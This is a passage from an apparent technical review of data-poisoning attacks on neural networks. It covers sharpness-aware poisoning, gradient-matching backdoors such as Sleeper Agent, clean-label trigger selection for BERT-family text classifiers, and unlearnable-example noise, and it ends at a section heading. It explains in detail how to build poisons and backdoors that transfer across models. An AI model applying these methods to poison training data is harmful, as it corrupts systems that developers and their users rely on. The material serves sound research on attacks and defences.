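Sharpness is the largest rise in the loss that a change $v$ of length at most $\rho$ can cause. At a minimum of the loss, it is roughly $h\rho^2/2$, where $h$ is the largest curvature in any direction. With $\rho=0.1$, a curvature of 10 gives a sharpness of 0.05, and a curvature of 1,000 gives 5.

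Two networks can have the same input gradients but different sharpness. For example, consider a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that gives an input $x$ the score $a\max(0,bx)$. It computes the same scores with $a=b=1$ as with $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, so the input gradients are identical. If the only training example is $x=1$, the correct score is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, moving the weights by at most 0.05 can raise the loss to 0.0026 in the first version and to 0.125 in the second, about 48 times as much. The earlier results on regularization and loss variability in linear classifiers are therefore not evidence about sharpness.

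### Searching for the worst nearby model

As mentioned earlier, He and colleagues want a poison that works even on the least favourable model that fits the poisoned data. If $\tau$ is the highest training loss they allow, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_\Delta\;\max_{\theta:\,\mathcal L(\theta;\Delta)\le\tau}\;\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta).$$

Nobody can search all these models, so they search only near the surrogate's weights $\hat\theta$:

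$$\min_\Delta\;\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}\;\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\hat\theta+v).$$

This resembles the definition of sharpness, but with the attacker's loss in place of the training loss. The attacker approximates the worst $v$ by taking one step of length $\rho$ up the gradient:

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\hat\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\hat\theta)\rVert}.$$

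For a targeted poison, the attacker then runs gradient matching as before, except that the poisons' gradient, still computed at $\hat\theta$, must now match the target's gradient at $\hat\theta+\hat v$.

For a small $\rho$, the target's gradient at the moved weights is approximately the gradient of $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\rho\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\rVert$, so a training step that follows it lowers both the attacker's loss and the slope of that loss. Suppose the attacker's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+10\theta_2^2)$ and the surrogate is at $(4,\,0.3)$, where the gradient is $(4,3)$. With $\rho=0.5$, the attacker moves the weights by $(0.4,\,0.3)$, and the gradient there is $(4.4,\,6)$. The poison now changes the second weight more, where a small error by the attacker would matter most.

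The algorithm simplifies the objective. In the objective, the surrogate has trained on the current poison, but in the targeted attack it has trained only on clean data. The attacker keeps $\hat v$ fixed while altering the images, so the "worst" model does not respond to the poison. The backdoor version is closer to the objective because the attacker periodically retrains the surrogate on the poison and recomputes $\hat v$.

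### What a nearby model can represent

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, apply the same idea to recommender systems and give a condition under which it must help. If the victim's weights $\theta_v$ lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's, and the gradient of the attacker's loss changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_v)\le\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\hat\theta)\rVert+\tfrac12M\epsilon^2.$$

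An ordinary attack lowers only the first term on the right, while a sharpness-aware attack lowers the first two.

The condition almost certainly fails for an image classifier trained from scratch. He and colleagues use a radius of 0.05. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a move of that length changes a typical weight by about 0.000015. Two random initializations differ by far more than this.

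Nearby models could still be informative because distance between weights is a poor measure of how differently two networks behave. Networks with very different weights can make the same predictions, as in the earlier example of swapped neurons, and a small, well-chosen change to the weights can reverse the prediction for one image. Even if two training runs end far apart, a small change to the surrogate might therefore reproduce the difference in how they handle the target. This hypothesis is plausible but not mathematically guaranteed.

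Nor can the attacker cover other training runs by enlarging the neighbourhood. He and colleagues tried five radii:

| Radius $\rho$ | Targeted poison | Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 76.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.05 | 80.4% | 97.1% |
| 0.1 | 82.1% | 97.6% |
| 0.2 | 77.5% | 96.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.3% | 83.2% |

At 0.5, both attacks did worse than without the sharpness step, where they succeeded about 73% and 92% of the time. Xie and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall, and suggest that a large step moves the surrogate too far from what training would produce. The single-step approximation of the worst model also becomes less accurate over longer distances.

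The argument is weaker still when the victim has a different architecture. The surrogate and the victim then have different sets of weights, so no $v$ turns a ResNet-18 into a VGG11. He and colleagues acknowledge that their search covers only the surrogate's architecture. Xie and colleagues argue that recommender models with different designs end up close together because they all learn a vector for each user and each item. But many of these models score an item by the inner product of the two vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every score unchanged while moving the weights a long way, so these models are not guaranteed to end up close together.

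### Sharpness changes when the weights are rescaled

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its predictions. For example, the two versions of the two-weight network above give the same output for every input, so any poison that works on one works on the other, yet their sharpness differs by a factor of 48. Sharpness alone therefore cannot explain why a poison works on a finished model.

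In ResNet-18, multiplying the weights that feed a batch normalization layer by ten also leaves the network's output essentially unchanged, because the layer rescales the result. A radius of 0.05 then covers only a tenth of the relative change in those weights. The cosine in ordinary gradient matching also depends on scale. If a rescaling divides one entry of every gradient by ten and multiplies another by ten, the perpendicular gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ become $(0.1,10)$ and $(0.1,-10)$, which point in almost opposite directions.

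However, the objection does not undermine the measured gains from the sharpness step, because comparing two attacks on the same surrogate involves no rescaling. It does make it hard to interpret a radius of 0.05 or to use the same radius for different architectures.

One remedy is to limit each weight's change relative to its size. If every weight in the two-weight network may change by at most 5%, the score on the training example can rise to 1.1025 in both versions. Researchers have proposed several new definitions of the neighbourhood for sharpness-aware training, according to *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025). He et al. left other definitions of sharpness to future work, so their results do not show whether a scale-independent definition would produce poisons that transfer better.

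### Gains on the same and on other architectures

He et al. built targeted poisons on ResNet-18 and tested them on four architectures, using CIFAR-10 with a 1% poisoning budget and a perturbation bound of 16 pixel levels.

| Victim | Gradient matching | With the sharpness step | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 80.1% | 7.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.5% | 75.2% | 6.7 |
| VGG11 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 4.7 |
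| Vision transformer (pretrained) | 36.2% | 41.5% | 5.3 |

The sharpness step helped about equally on all the victim architectures, so the gaps between them remained. Attack success on VGG11 was 30 points lower than on ResNet-18 without the step and 32.5 points lower with it. The gap between ResNet-18 and the transformer also grew slightly, from 37 to 39 points. The transformer started from pretrained weights, which may have contributed to its resistance.

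The standard errors on ResNet-18 are about 3.5 points, so a 7-point gain in a single setting could be due to chance. But the sharpness step also raised the success rate in every other combination of bound and budget tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some gains were much larger. On CIFAR-100, with a 1% budget and a bound of 8 levels, success on ResNet-18 rose from 62% to 87%.

These results suggest that ordinary gradient matching fits the poison partly to the surrogate's exact weights. He and colleagues also plotted the attacker's loss around poisoned networks, and it looks smoother for the sharpness-aware poisons. A stronger test would move the surrogate's weights by the same distance in a random direction. If that helped as much, the gain would not come from preparing for the worst case.

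Using several different surrogates still improves the sharpness-aware targeted attack. Going from one surrogate to eight raised its success rate from 80% to 87%, but increased the time needed to build it from 157 to 1,562 seconds. The sharpness step is therefore a quick way to get part of the benefit of an ensemble.

### Two figures for the same backdoor on VGG11

Two tables in the paper by He and colleagues appear to contradict each other. Both list the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also uses gradient matching, on VGG11 victims with the same dataset, budget and bound. One gives 85.8% and the other 31.9%, although the paper states that all poisons came from ResNet-18.

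The most likely explanation is that the higher figure comes from poisons built on VGG11. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) reported 75% on VGG11 when the surrogate was also a VGG11, but only 32% when it was a single ResNet-18. That 32% is almost the same as the lower figure in the later paper.

If this is right, only the lower figure measures transfer between architectures. The sharpness step raised it from 31.9% to 37.4%, about the same gain as for targeted poisons. The higher figure rose from 85.8% to 94.3%. If that were mistaken for transfer from ResNet-18, the architecture gap would seem to have almost disappeared.

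### Flatness in attacks on recommenders and code models

Xie and colleagues report better results for the attacker. They add fake users to a recommender system's data to make it recommend chosen items to real users. On MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings, they added one fake user for every 100 real ones. The table shows the share of real users who had at least one of the chosen films among their top 20 recommendations. The surrogate was WRMF, a model that represents users and films as vectors. BPR and LightGCN are models with other training objectives or designs.

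| Victim | No attack | Ordinary attack | With the sharpness step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRMF | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| BPR | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |

Here the sharpness step helped more on the unseen models than on the surrogate's own design, unlike in the image experiments. This may be because recommender models are more alike than image classifiers, as Xie and colleagues assume. But the paper gives two different no-attack figures, 1.5% and 2.4%, for another victim model on the same dataset, so its exact numbers may be unreliable.

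In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), the attacker trains the surrogate itself to have a flat training loss, then builds triggers for models that process program code. He and colleagues instead flatten the attacker's loss and don't change how the surrogate is trained. The argument for flattening the surrogate's loss is that a surrogate in a flat region has learned more general features of code, which a victim trained on another dataset will probably share.

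### Victims trained with other recipes

He and colleagues also varied the victim's training recipe while keeping its architecture fixed at ResNet-18. *Cut-Out* blanks out a random square in each training image. *Mix-Up* trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) favors weights around which the training loss is flat. Each cell shows the success rate without and with the attacker's sharpness step.

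| Victim's training | Targeted poison | Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard (SGD) | 73.1% / 80.1% | 91.8% / 97.1% |
| Adam optimizer | 80.2% / 85.4% | 92.3% / 97.7% |
| Cut-Out | 82.4% / 90.3% | 97.8% / 100% |
| Mix-Up | 58.4% / 65.5% | 69.7% / 76.5% |
| SAM | 74.3% / 80.7% | 79.9% / 85.3% |

Only Mix-Up clearly weakened both attacks. If Mix-Up blends 70% of a poison image with 30% of another image, a change of 16 levels shrinks to about 11 and is mixed with unrelated content. Souri and colleagues found a similar drop for their backdoor, from 85% to 70%. An attacker who simulated Mix-Up while building the poison might recover some of this loss, as attackers did with flips and crops. Cut-Out seems to have made the victims slightly easier to poison.

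A victim trained with SAM can have a flat loss landscape and still be vulnerable to poisoning. SAM weakened the backdoor but made almost no difference to the targeted poison. Because SAM flattens the loss on the poisoned training set, it may preserve what the victim learns from both the poison and the clean images. Against an availability poison that altered every training image, SAM gave some protection, raising the victim's accuracy from 21% to 29%. When the attacker used the sharpness step, accuracy under SAM fell to 11%, little better than guessing among ten classes.

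Longer training also weakens targeted poisons. Gradient matching succeeded about 90% of the time on victims that Geiping and colleagues trained for 40 epochs. With the same bound and budget, He and colleagues trained theirs for 160 epochs and got 73%, a drop they attribute to the number of epochs. They also compared the two lengths themselves and found lower success after 160 epochs. Backdoors seem more durable, since the sharpness-aware version stayed effective through 500 epochs and under a learning rate that repeatedly rose and fell.

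None of these tests varies weight decay, the deep-learning counterpart of the penalty that protected linear classifiers. Geiping and colleagues trained their victim models with weight decay, so an ordinary amount does not prevent the attack. Their result does not show whether a much stronger penalty would help.

*Differentially private training* directly limits the influence of each example. At every step, the developer caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. The cap alone may not stop gradient matching, because hundreds of short poison gradients that point the same way can still add up. Noise large enough to hide their sum also hides much of what the model would learn from the clean images.

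This defence greatly reduced accuracy in both tests. Geiping and colleagues could get the success rate of their targeted poison below 15% on CIFAR-10 only by losing more than 20 percentage points of validation accuracy. Souri and colleagues reduced their backdoor's success rate from 85% to 13%, but the victim's accuracy fell from 92% to 70%.

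## Transfer of clean-label backdoor triggers

A backdoor, unlike a targeted poison, has to work on a whole class of images, including ones the attacker has never seen. The victim model must learn to associate the trigger with the attacker's chosen class strongly enough to override the real content of new images.

The simplest backdoor attack needs no surrogate model, because the attacker pastes a visible patch onto training images from other classes and relabels them as the target class. The training data then contain the trigger itself, and *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) notes that a sufficiently expressive model can learn both the clean and the backdoor relationship. Almost any modern network should therefore learn the backdoor, but a human reviewer can spot both the patch and the wrong labels.

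Correct labels make the attack harder to spot but harder for the victim model to learn. If a picture of a dog has a patch and the label "dog", a model can predict the label from the dog alone. Suppose a linear model is fitted by least squares to two features, content and trigger. The content feature averages +1 in the attacker's class and −1 in the other class. The trigger feature averages 0 in clean data, with a variance of 0.1. The attacker adds 1 to the trigger feature in 10% of the training examples, all of them correctly labelled members of the attacker's class. If the content feature has no noise, it predicts every label perfectly and the trigger gets a weight of zero. If the content feature has noise with a variance of 1, the trigger gets a weight of 0.26. That weight would be 0.72 if the attacker instead took the examples from the other class and relabelled them.

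Some clean-label attacks use a surrogate only to decide where to put a fixed trigger, while others use it to optimise the pixels of the poison.

### Choosing which examples carry a fixed trigger

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, the study mentioned earlier, uses the surrogate only to select examples. The trigger is fixed, for example the inserted sentence "I watched this movie". The most successful strategy inserts it into the correctly labelled texts for which the surrogate gives the correct class the lowest probability.

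The gradient of the usual classification loss explains why this helps. In a logistic model, an example's push on the trigger's weight is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct label. This factor is 0.01 for a text whose correct label gets 99% probability, and 0.9 for a text whose correct label gets 10%.

The table shows success rates for the inserted sentence on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, when the attacker poisons 2% of the training set.

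| How the attacker chooses examples | BERT victim | RoBERTa victim | DistilBERT victim | LSTM victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 10% | 6% | 12% | 13% |
| With an LSTM | 44% | 5% | 55% | 16% |
| With BERT | 62% | 90% | 74% | 16% |
| With DistilBERT | 72% | 91% | 78% | 21% |

The LSTM is a worse surrogate for the three transformers than another transformer is, but selections made with it still beat random ones by a wide margin on BERT and DistilBERT. A BERT surrogate is not the best one for a BERT victim. For LSTM victims, the choice of surrogate hardly matters. Their low attack success rates seem to occur because the LSTM does not learn this trigger well, rather than because the attack fails to transfer.

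On SST2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, selection by the LSTM gave success rates of 81% on BERT and 98% on DistilBERT, but 0% on RoBERTa. The 0% may have little to do with transfer. Random selection also scored 0% on RoBERTa, in a test where the victim's accuracy on clean text was only 49.9%. That is no better than guessing between two classes, so the victim had apparently failed to learn the task. The study does not report RoBERTa's clean accuracy for the test that used LSTM selection.

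Triggers transfer well between the transformers, but this is also a fairly easy case. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, and RoBERTa is a retrained variant of it. The attacker trains the surrogate on the victim's own training data, so both models are likely to have difficulty classifying the same texts.

The surrogate's even smaller role explains the 3.28-point figure from *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*. In that test, the trigger is a fixed white square and the attacker relabels the poisoned images, so the attack is not clean-label. One trigger sends different classes to different wrong labels, and the surrogate only helps decide which class goes where. The attack uses it to group similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and send them to a dissimilar one, such as trucks.

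With a ResNet-18 victim, five target classes and 0.2% of the data poisoned, success rates ranged from 69.7% to 74.5% across surrogates with three architectures and two optimizers, compared with about 51% for a random assignment of classes. The surrogate was therefore useful, but its architecture and optimizer made little difference, presumably because most competent networks learn similar relationships between classes, such as cats being closer to dogs than to trucks. The result does not show that poison with optimised pixels transfers equally well.

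### Hidden triggers and a shared extractor

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data. Their poisons are correctly labeled and look like ordinary images of the attacker's class, but in the surrogate's feature space they lie close to images of another class (the source class) with the trigger pasted on. Their method is feature collision with triggered images in place of a single target.

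A collision with one triggered image might work only for that image and trigger position. Saha and colleagues therefore match the poisons to many source images, with the trigger in random places. Ensemble attacks average over networks in the same way, but averaging over images and trigger positions helps the backdoor work on new images and does not prepare the attack for a different victim model.

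They tested the attack on AlexNet, an early convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, which the developer then adapted to distinguish two classes. The attacker added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the attacker's class. A trigger covering less than 2% of the image could lower accuracy on unseen source images from 98% to 40%. Because there were only two classes, the model assigned the other 60% of the triggered images to the attacker's class. In the test with randomly chosen pairs of classes, accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

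The attack depends heavily on the shared extractor. According to Souri and colleagues, it works only when the victim's pretrained network is fixed and known to the attacker. When they trained victims from scratch on CIFAR-10, its success rate was 3.5% on ResNet-18, 3.8% on MobileNet-V2 and 5.0% on VGG11. Targeted feature-collision poisons also mostly failed on victims trained from scratch.

Souri and colleagues also tested an earlier clean-label attack by Turner, Tsipras and Madry, which uses a surrogate to make images hard to classify and then pastes the trigger onto them. The trigger patches are normally visible. When Souri and colleagues made them faint enough to stay within 16 brightness levels, the success rate was only 3–5%, because the victim responded only weakly to the trigger and the surrogate's alterations could not make up for that.

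### Matching the gradient of a whole triggered class

Sleeper Agent, by Souri and colleagues, also hides the trigger but works on victims trained from scratch. It uses gradient matching, but unlike the targeted version, it averages the loss over many triggered source images, each with the attacker's label, and matches the poisons' parameter gradient to the gradient of that average.

Gradient matching alone was not very effective. Souri and colleagues added two steps, which they tested on ResNet-18 surrogates and victims with a 1% budget and a bound of 16 levels:

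| Version of the attack | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient matching with randomly placed triggers | 34% |
| With retraining of the surrogate | 59% |
| With selection of influential images | 63% |
| With both | 85% |

The selection step chooses images with large parameter gradients on the surrogate. Images that the surrogate already classifies confidently have small gradients, so this step resembles the selection of confusing texts.

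Periodically retraining the surrogate on the current poison lets its weights respond to the poison, as the victim's weights will. Four rounds of retraining raised the success rate from 63% to 85%, and eight rounds raised it only to 86%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of images poisoned, two rounds raised the rate from 22% to 44%.

In an experiment that used only ResNet-18s, Souri and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the poisons' gradient and the attacker's gradient while a victim trained. The full attack kept the two gradients far better aligned than the version without the added steps. Retraining on one network thus seems to improve predictions of how another network with the same architecture will respond.

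The trigger can be almost arbitrary, since the attack succeeded 82% of the time on average across randomly generated patches. The poisons also do not have to come from the attacker's class. When Souri and colleagues drew them from all ten classes, the attack succeeded 42% of the time with a 1% budget and 67% with a 3% budget. The gradient explanation fits this result better because it concerns only the poisons' combined effect on the weights. A simple association between a faint pattern and one label cannot easily explain it, since the poisons had many different labels.

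However, for some pairs of classes, almost every triggered image fooled the victim, while for others few did. Souri and colleagues suggest that large objects can dominate an image even when it contains the trigger.

### Sleeper Agent on other architectures

Sleeper Agent is much less effective when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's. Using an ensemble of surrogates with different architectures recovers some of that effectiveness. In the next table, the attacker retrains the single surrogates but not the ensembles.

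| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network with the victim's architecture | 85% | 73% | 75% |
| One ResNet-18 | 85% | 29% | 32% |
| Four networks with the two other architectures | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Six networks with all three architectures | 68% | 67% | 85% |

The third row is the best test of transfer to an unknown architecture, because the attacker has no surrogate like the victim. Four surrogates unlike the victim worked better on MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 than one ResNet-18 did, even without retraining. On ResNet-18, their 63% equals the rate for a single ResNet-18 surrogate without retraining. Gradient matching must therefore exploit some properties that quite different convolutional networks share. Including the victim's architecture still helped greatly on MobileNet-V2 and VGG11, so the poisons also rely on properties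 specific to an architecture.

Clean-label backdoor poisons built on VGG11 succeeded 57% of the time on ResNet-18, while those built on ResNet-18 succeeded 32% of the time on VGG11. Chen and colleagues found the same asymmetry for targeted gradient matching.

Changing the architecture seems to weaken the backdoor more than it weakens a targeted poison. He and colleagues found that the targeted attack did only about five points worse on MobileNet-V2 than on ResNet-18, while Sleeper Agent's success rate fell from 92% to 30%. On a pretrained vision transformer, Sleeper Agent succeeded 25% of the time.

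Clean-label backdoors may be hard to transfer between architectures because the trigger must affect a whole class of images. Retraining the surrogate may also make transfer harder, since it fits the poison to how one architecture responds. The transfer results from Souri and colleagues do not include a lone ResNet-18 surrogate without retraining, so they cannot show whether retraining helps or hurts on other architectures.

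### What theory predicts about the trigger

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a trigger's strength and direction affect a backdoor. The victim is a regularized linear classifier trained on data from two bell-shaped clusters. The attacker adds a trigger to examples from one class and changes their labels, so the theory does not directly cover clean-label attacks.

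Let $\alpha$ be the trigger's strength in the training data and $h_v$ the weight that the trained model gives to the trigger's direction. For squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, they find that approximately

$$h_v(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}.$$

$A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive and depend on the data, the regularization and the share of poison. The weight rises with $\alpha$ until $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$, then falls. When the trigger is very strong, the model can fit the poisoned examples with only a small weight on it. The attacker often cannot make the trigger as strong at test time, so the small weight has too little effect.

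Success at test time depends on whether the trigger outweighs the content. If $h_\mu$ is the model's alignment with the real difference between the classes, $\sigma$ the spread of its scores and $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ the trigger's strength at test time, the success rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h_v-h_\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attack succeeds half the time when $\alpha_{\text{test}}=h_\mu/h_v$.

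The table gives this strength for the two-feature model, with unlimited training data, a content variance of 1 and 10% poison. A lower number means a more vulnerable victim. Any penalty is half the squared length of the weight vector. The last row applies the same calculation to correctly labelled poison.

| Victim and poison | Training strength 1 | Training strength 3 | Training strength 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
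| No penalty, trigger variance 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| No penalty, trigger variance 1 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| With penalty, trigger variance 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| No penalty, trigger variance 0.1, correct labels | 1.9 | 3.0 | 9.1 |

The first two rows illustrate another of the theory's results, that the most effective trigger lies in the direction in which clean data vary least. Training on clean examples does little to keep the trigger's weight small in that direction. This could help an attacker who does not know the victim model, because the variance depends only on the data. A surrogate and victim trained on similar data should share the same low-variance directions, and the attacker might be able to find them without training a surrogate.

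The best training strength is less likely to transfer. An attacker who tuned the trigger on the unpenalised model would choose a training strength of 1 from the table. They would then need a test strength of 2.6 to fool the penalised victim, compared with 1.5 if they had chosen a training strength of 3. Regularization also does not always protect the victim, since at a training strength of 10 the penalised victim is easier to fool than the unpenalised one.

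These predictions about unseen victims are inferences from the theory, since Flynn and colleagues analyse how the trigger affects a given model rather than how it transfers between models. But they found the same peak in success, and the same advantage for low-variance directions, in ResNet-18s trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. The theory's main results may therefore extend beyond linear classifiers, although the best trigger strength for a deep network might not match the formula.

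The formula assumes a trigger unrelated to what distinguishes the classes. *Narcissus* (Zeng and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the trigger from features of the attacker's class. In the two-feature model, even without poison, a trigger that adds 1 to the content feature moves the average input from the other class to the decision boundary. Such a trigger works partly as an evasion attack, and the victim learns from clean data much of the association the attacker needs. Transfer then depends mainly on whether the surrogate and victim recognise the class by the same features.

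## Availability poisons as easily learned shortcuts

Many availability poisons teach the victim to associate a faint pattern with each label, much as a backdoor does with its trigger. But the test images don't contain these patterns, so a victim that relies on them makes mistakes.

Availability poisons usually alter every training image, whereas most attackers in the earlier sections controlled only a small share of the training data. The "attacker" is often someone who publishes photographs and does not want companies to train models on them. Researchers call the altered data *unlearnable*.

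### Error-minimizing noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed noise that makes the training loss as low as possible (this is a different group from the one behind MetaPoison). With noise $\delta_i$ on image $x_i$, the attacker solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta).$$

This is a *min-min* problem because the weights and the noise are both chosen to minimize the same loss. The objective does not include the loss on clean data, which an availability attacker wants to raise.

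The attacker starts from an untrained surrogate and trains it for a few steps on the noisy images. They then adjust the noise on each image to lower the surrogate's loss, keeping it within the perturbation bound, and repeat both steps until the surrogate makes almost no training errors. The surrogate trains only briefly in each round, presumably because a well-trained one would already recognise the images by their content, so changing the noise could lower its loss only a little.

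The noise can be *sample-wise*, with a different pattern for each image, or *class-wise*, with one pattern for each class. The attacker needs to compute only ten class-wise patterns for CIFAR-10, but a developer can find and remove them more easily than sample-wise ones.

### How the noise stops the model from learning the image

Images that a model already classifies confidently barely change its weights, and error-minimizing noise turns every training image into one of these.

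Suppose each image has a content value $c$, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the poison adds a noise value $n$, which is 2 for cats and −2 for dogs. The labels are also 1 and −1, and the model's score is $abc+vn$. The content passes through two weights, $a$ and $b$, because recognising it takes several layers, while the noise needs only one, $v$. Training starts from $a=0.1$, $b=-0.05$ and $v=0$, and lowers the squared difference between score and label in tiny steps.

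Without noise, the product $ab$ rises from −0.005 to 1, and the model classifies every image by its content. With noise, $v$ quickly reaches about 0.5, which is enough to give the correct score on its own. By then, $ab$ has only reached −0.002, and it stops changing because no training error remains. The model fits the training data perfectly but misclassifies every clean test image, because $n$ is 0 in those images and $ab$ has the wrong sign. If $a$ and $b$ had started with the same sign, the model would have classified clean images correctly, but $ab$ would still have stayed close to zero.

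### Transfer from one ResNet-18

Huang and colleagues generated their noise with a ResNet-18, changing pixels by at most 8 levels, and trained four architectures on the altered images. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, where random guessing would score 10%.

| Victim | Trained on clean images | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 19.9% | 16.4% |
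| ResNet-50 | 94% | 18.9% | 13.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95% | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| VGG-11 | 91–92% | 29.0% | 16.9% |

The noise damaged ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 about as much as the surrogate's own architecture. VGG-11 was somewhat more resistant to sample-wise noise. On 100 classes of ImageNet, class-wise noise lowered the accuracy of all four networks from 71–81% to 2–3%.

He et al. later found a similar pattern with sample-wise noise. Accuracy was about 21% on both ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, and 35% on VGG11. The sharpness step lowered accuracy on VGG11 to 20%, so part of the noise made without it seems to have been fitted to the surrogate's exact weights.

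These poisons transfer between architectures far better than gradient-matching poisons do, but they also have the advantage of covering every training image.

The noise can transfer between datasets. Huang and colleagues computed class-wise noise on ImageNet, matched each CIFAR-10 class to a similar-looking ImageNet class, and added the noise to the CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell to around 10% for all three architectures they tested, although the networks learned some useful features in the first epoch.

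### Linear models can read the noise

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found an explicit link between sample-wise noise and labels. They took the noise alone from four published attacks, gave each piece of noise its image's label, and trained simple classifiers to predict that label. Huang and colleagues had seen no such link, and thought that sample-wise noise worked differently from class-wise noise, which is an obvious clue to the label.

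| What the classifier sees | Linear model | Two-layer network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 100% | 100% |
| DeepConfuse (noise from a trained generator network) | 100% | 100% |
| Kernel-based noise | 100% | 100% |
| Error-maximizing noise, any wrong label | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Error-maximizing noise, chosen wrong label | 100% | 100% |

A flexible classifier can reach high training accuracy by memorising, but the same linear model reached only 50% on clean images, so memorising cannot explain its near-perfect training accuracies. The noise in each class must follow a pattern simple enough for a linear classifier to pick out, a property called *linear separability*. The noise was also linearly separable when Yu and colleagues changed the activation function in the surrogates, so this property does not come from the piecewise linear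 functions that standard networks compute.

Availability attacks differ greatly in what they optimise, and error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise even pursue opposite goals on the surrogate, yet they all produce noise that is separable by class. "Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts" concludes that this noise acts as a *shortcut*, a simple pattern that predicts the label and that the model learns instead of the real content. Earlier research had found shortcuts in natural data, such as the grass that some models use to recognise cows.

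### Noise made without a surrogate

Separability could still be a side effect of some other property that makes the poisons work. Yu and colleagues therefore made separable noise directly, without a surrogate or optimisation. For CIFAR-10, they assigned each class a random corner of a 25-dimensional cube and drew a separate point near that corner for each image. They turned each coordinate of the point into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, arranged the patches in a grid, cropped the grid to the size of the image, and reduced its amplitude until the noise was hard to see.

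Generating the synthetic noise takes a few seconds on one processor core, whereas generating error-minimizing noise for part of ImageNet took over seven hours on a GPU. The synthetic noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 13.5%, compared with 19.9% for error-minimizing noise. It also lowered accuracy to 14.9% on ResNet-50, 10.6% on DenseNet-121 and 28.3% on VGG-11.

This result weakens the claim that a poison needs gradient alignment between surrogate and victim. The noise does not depend on the images, and no surrogate was used, so there is no surrogate gradient to align with the victim's. The poison works on all four architectures because they all learn the pattern. For this type of poison, a surrogate may be just one way to find patterns that most networks learn easily. Two networks might well have similar gradients on such a poison, but the similarity would result from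 learning the same simple patterns.

The argument does not apply to targeted poisons, because a pattern that merely predicts each image's correct label does not make the victim misclassify one chosen image.

For an attack to succeed, linearly separable noise must also remain effective under the victim's training recipe. Yu and colleagues call linear separability sufficient, but another of their experiments contradicts this. When they drew a separate value for every pixel instead of using patches, the noise was still linearly separable, yet victims trained with random flips and crops reached high accuracy. They suggest that patches help because they give neighbouring pixels similar values, as in natural images.

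The shortcut also has to suit the victim's architecture. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla et al., 2022) compared several poisons on seven architectures, limiting the L2 norm of each image's noise to 1 (with pixel values between 0 and 1). The table shows the accuracy of four of these architectures on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Poison | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | EfficientNet | Vision transformer |
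| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-minimizing, built on ResNet-18 | 27% | 22% | 24% | 41% |
| Random pixels, same for the whole class | 18% | 82% | 87% | 74% |
| 16 random blocks, same for the whole class | 16% | 20% | 17% | 25% |
| Autoregressive | 12% | 12% | 13% | 20% |

When every image in a class gets the same pattern, a linear classifier can easily separate the classes, whether the patterns are random pixels or random blocks. The blocks damaged all four networks, but the pixels seriously damaged only ResNet-18. Linear separability is therefore an imperfect predictor of which patterns a particular deep network will learn easily.

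### Patterns that a linear model cannot read

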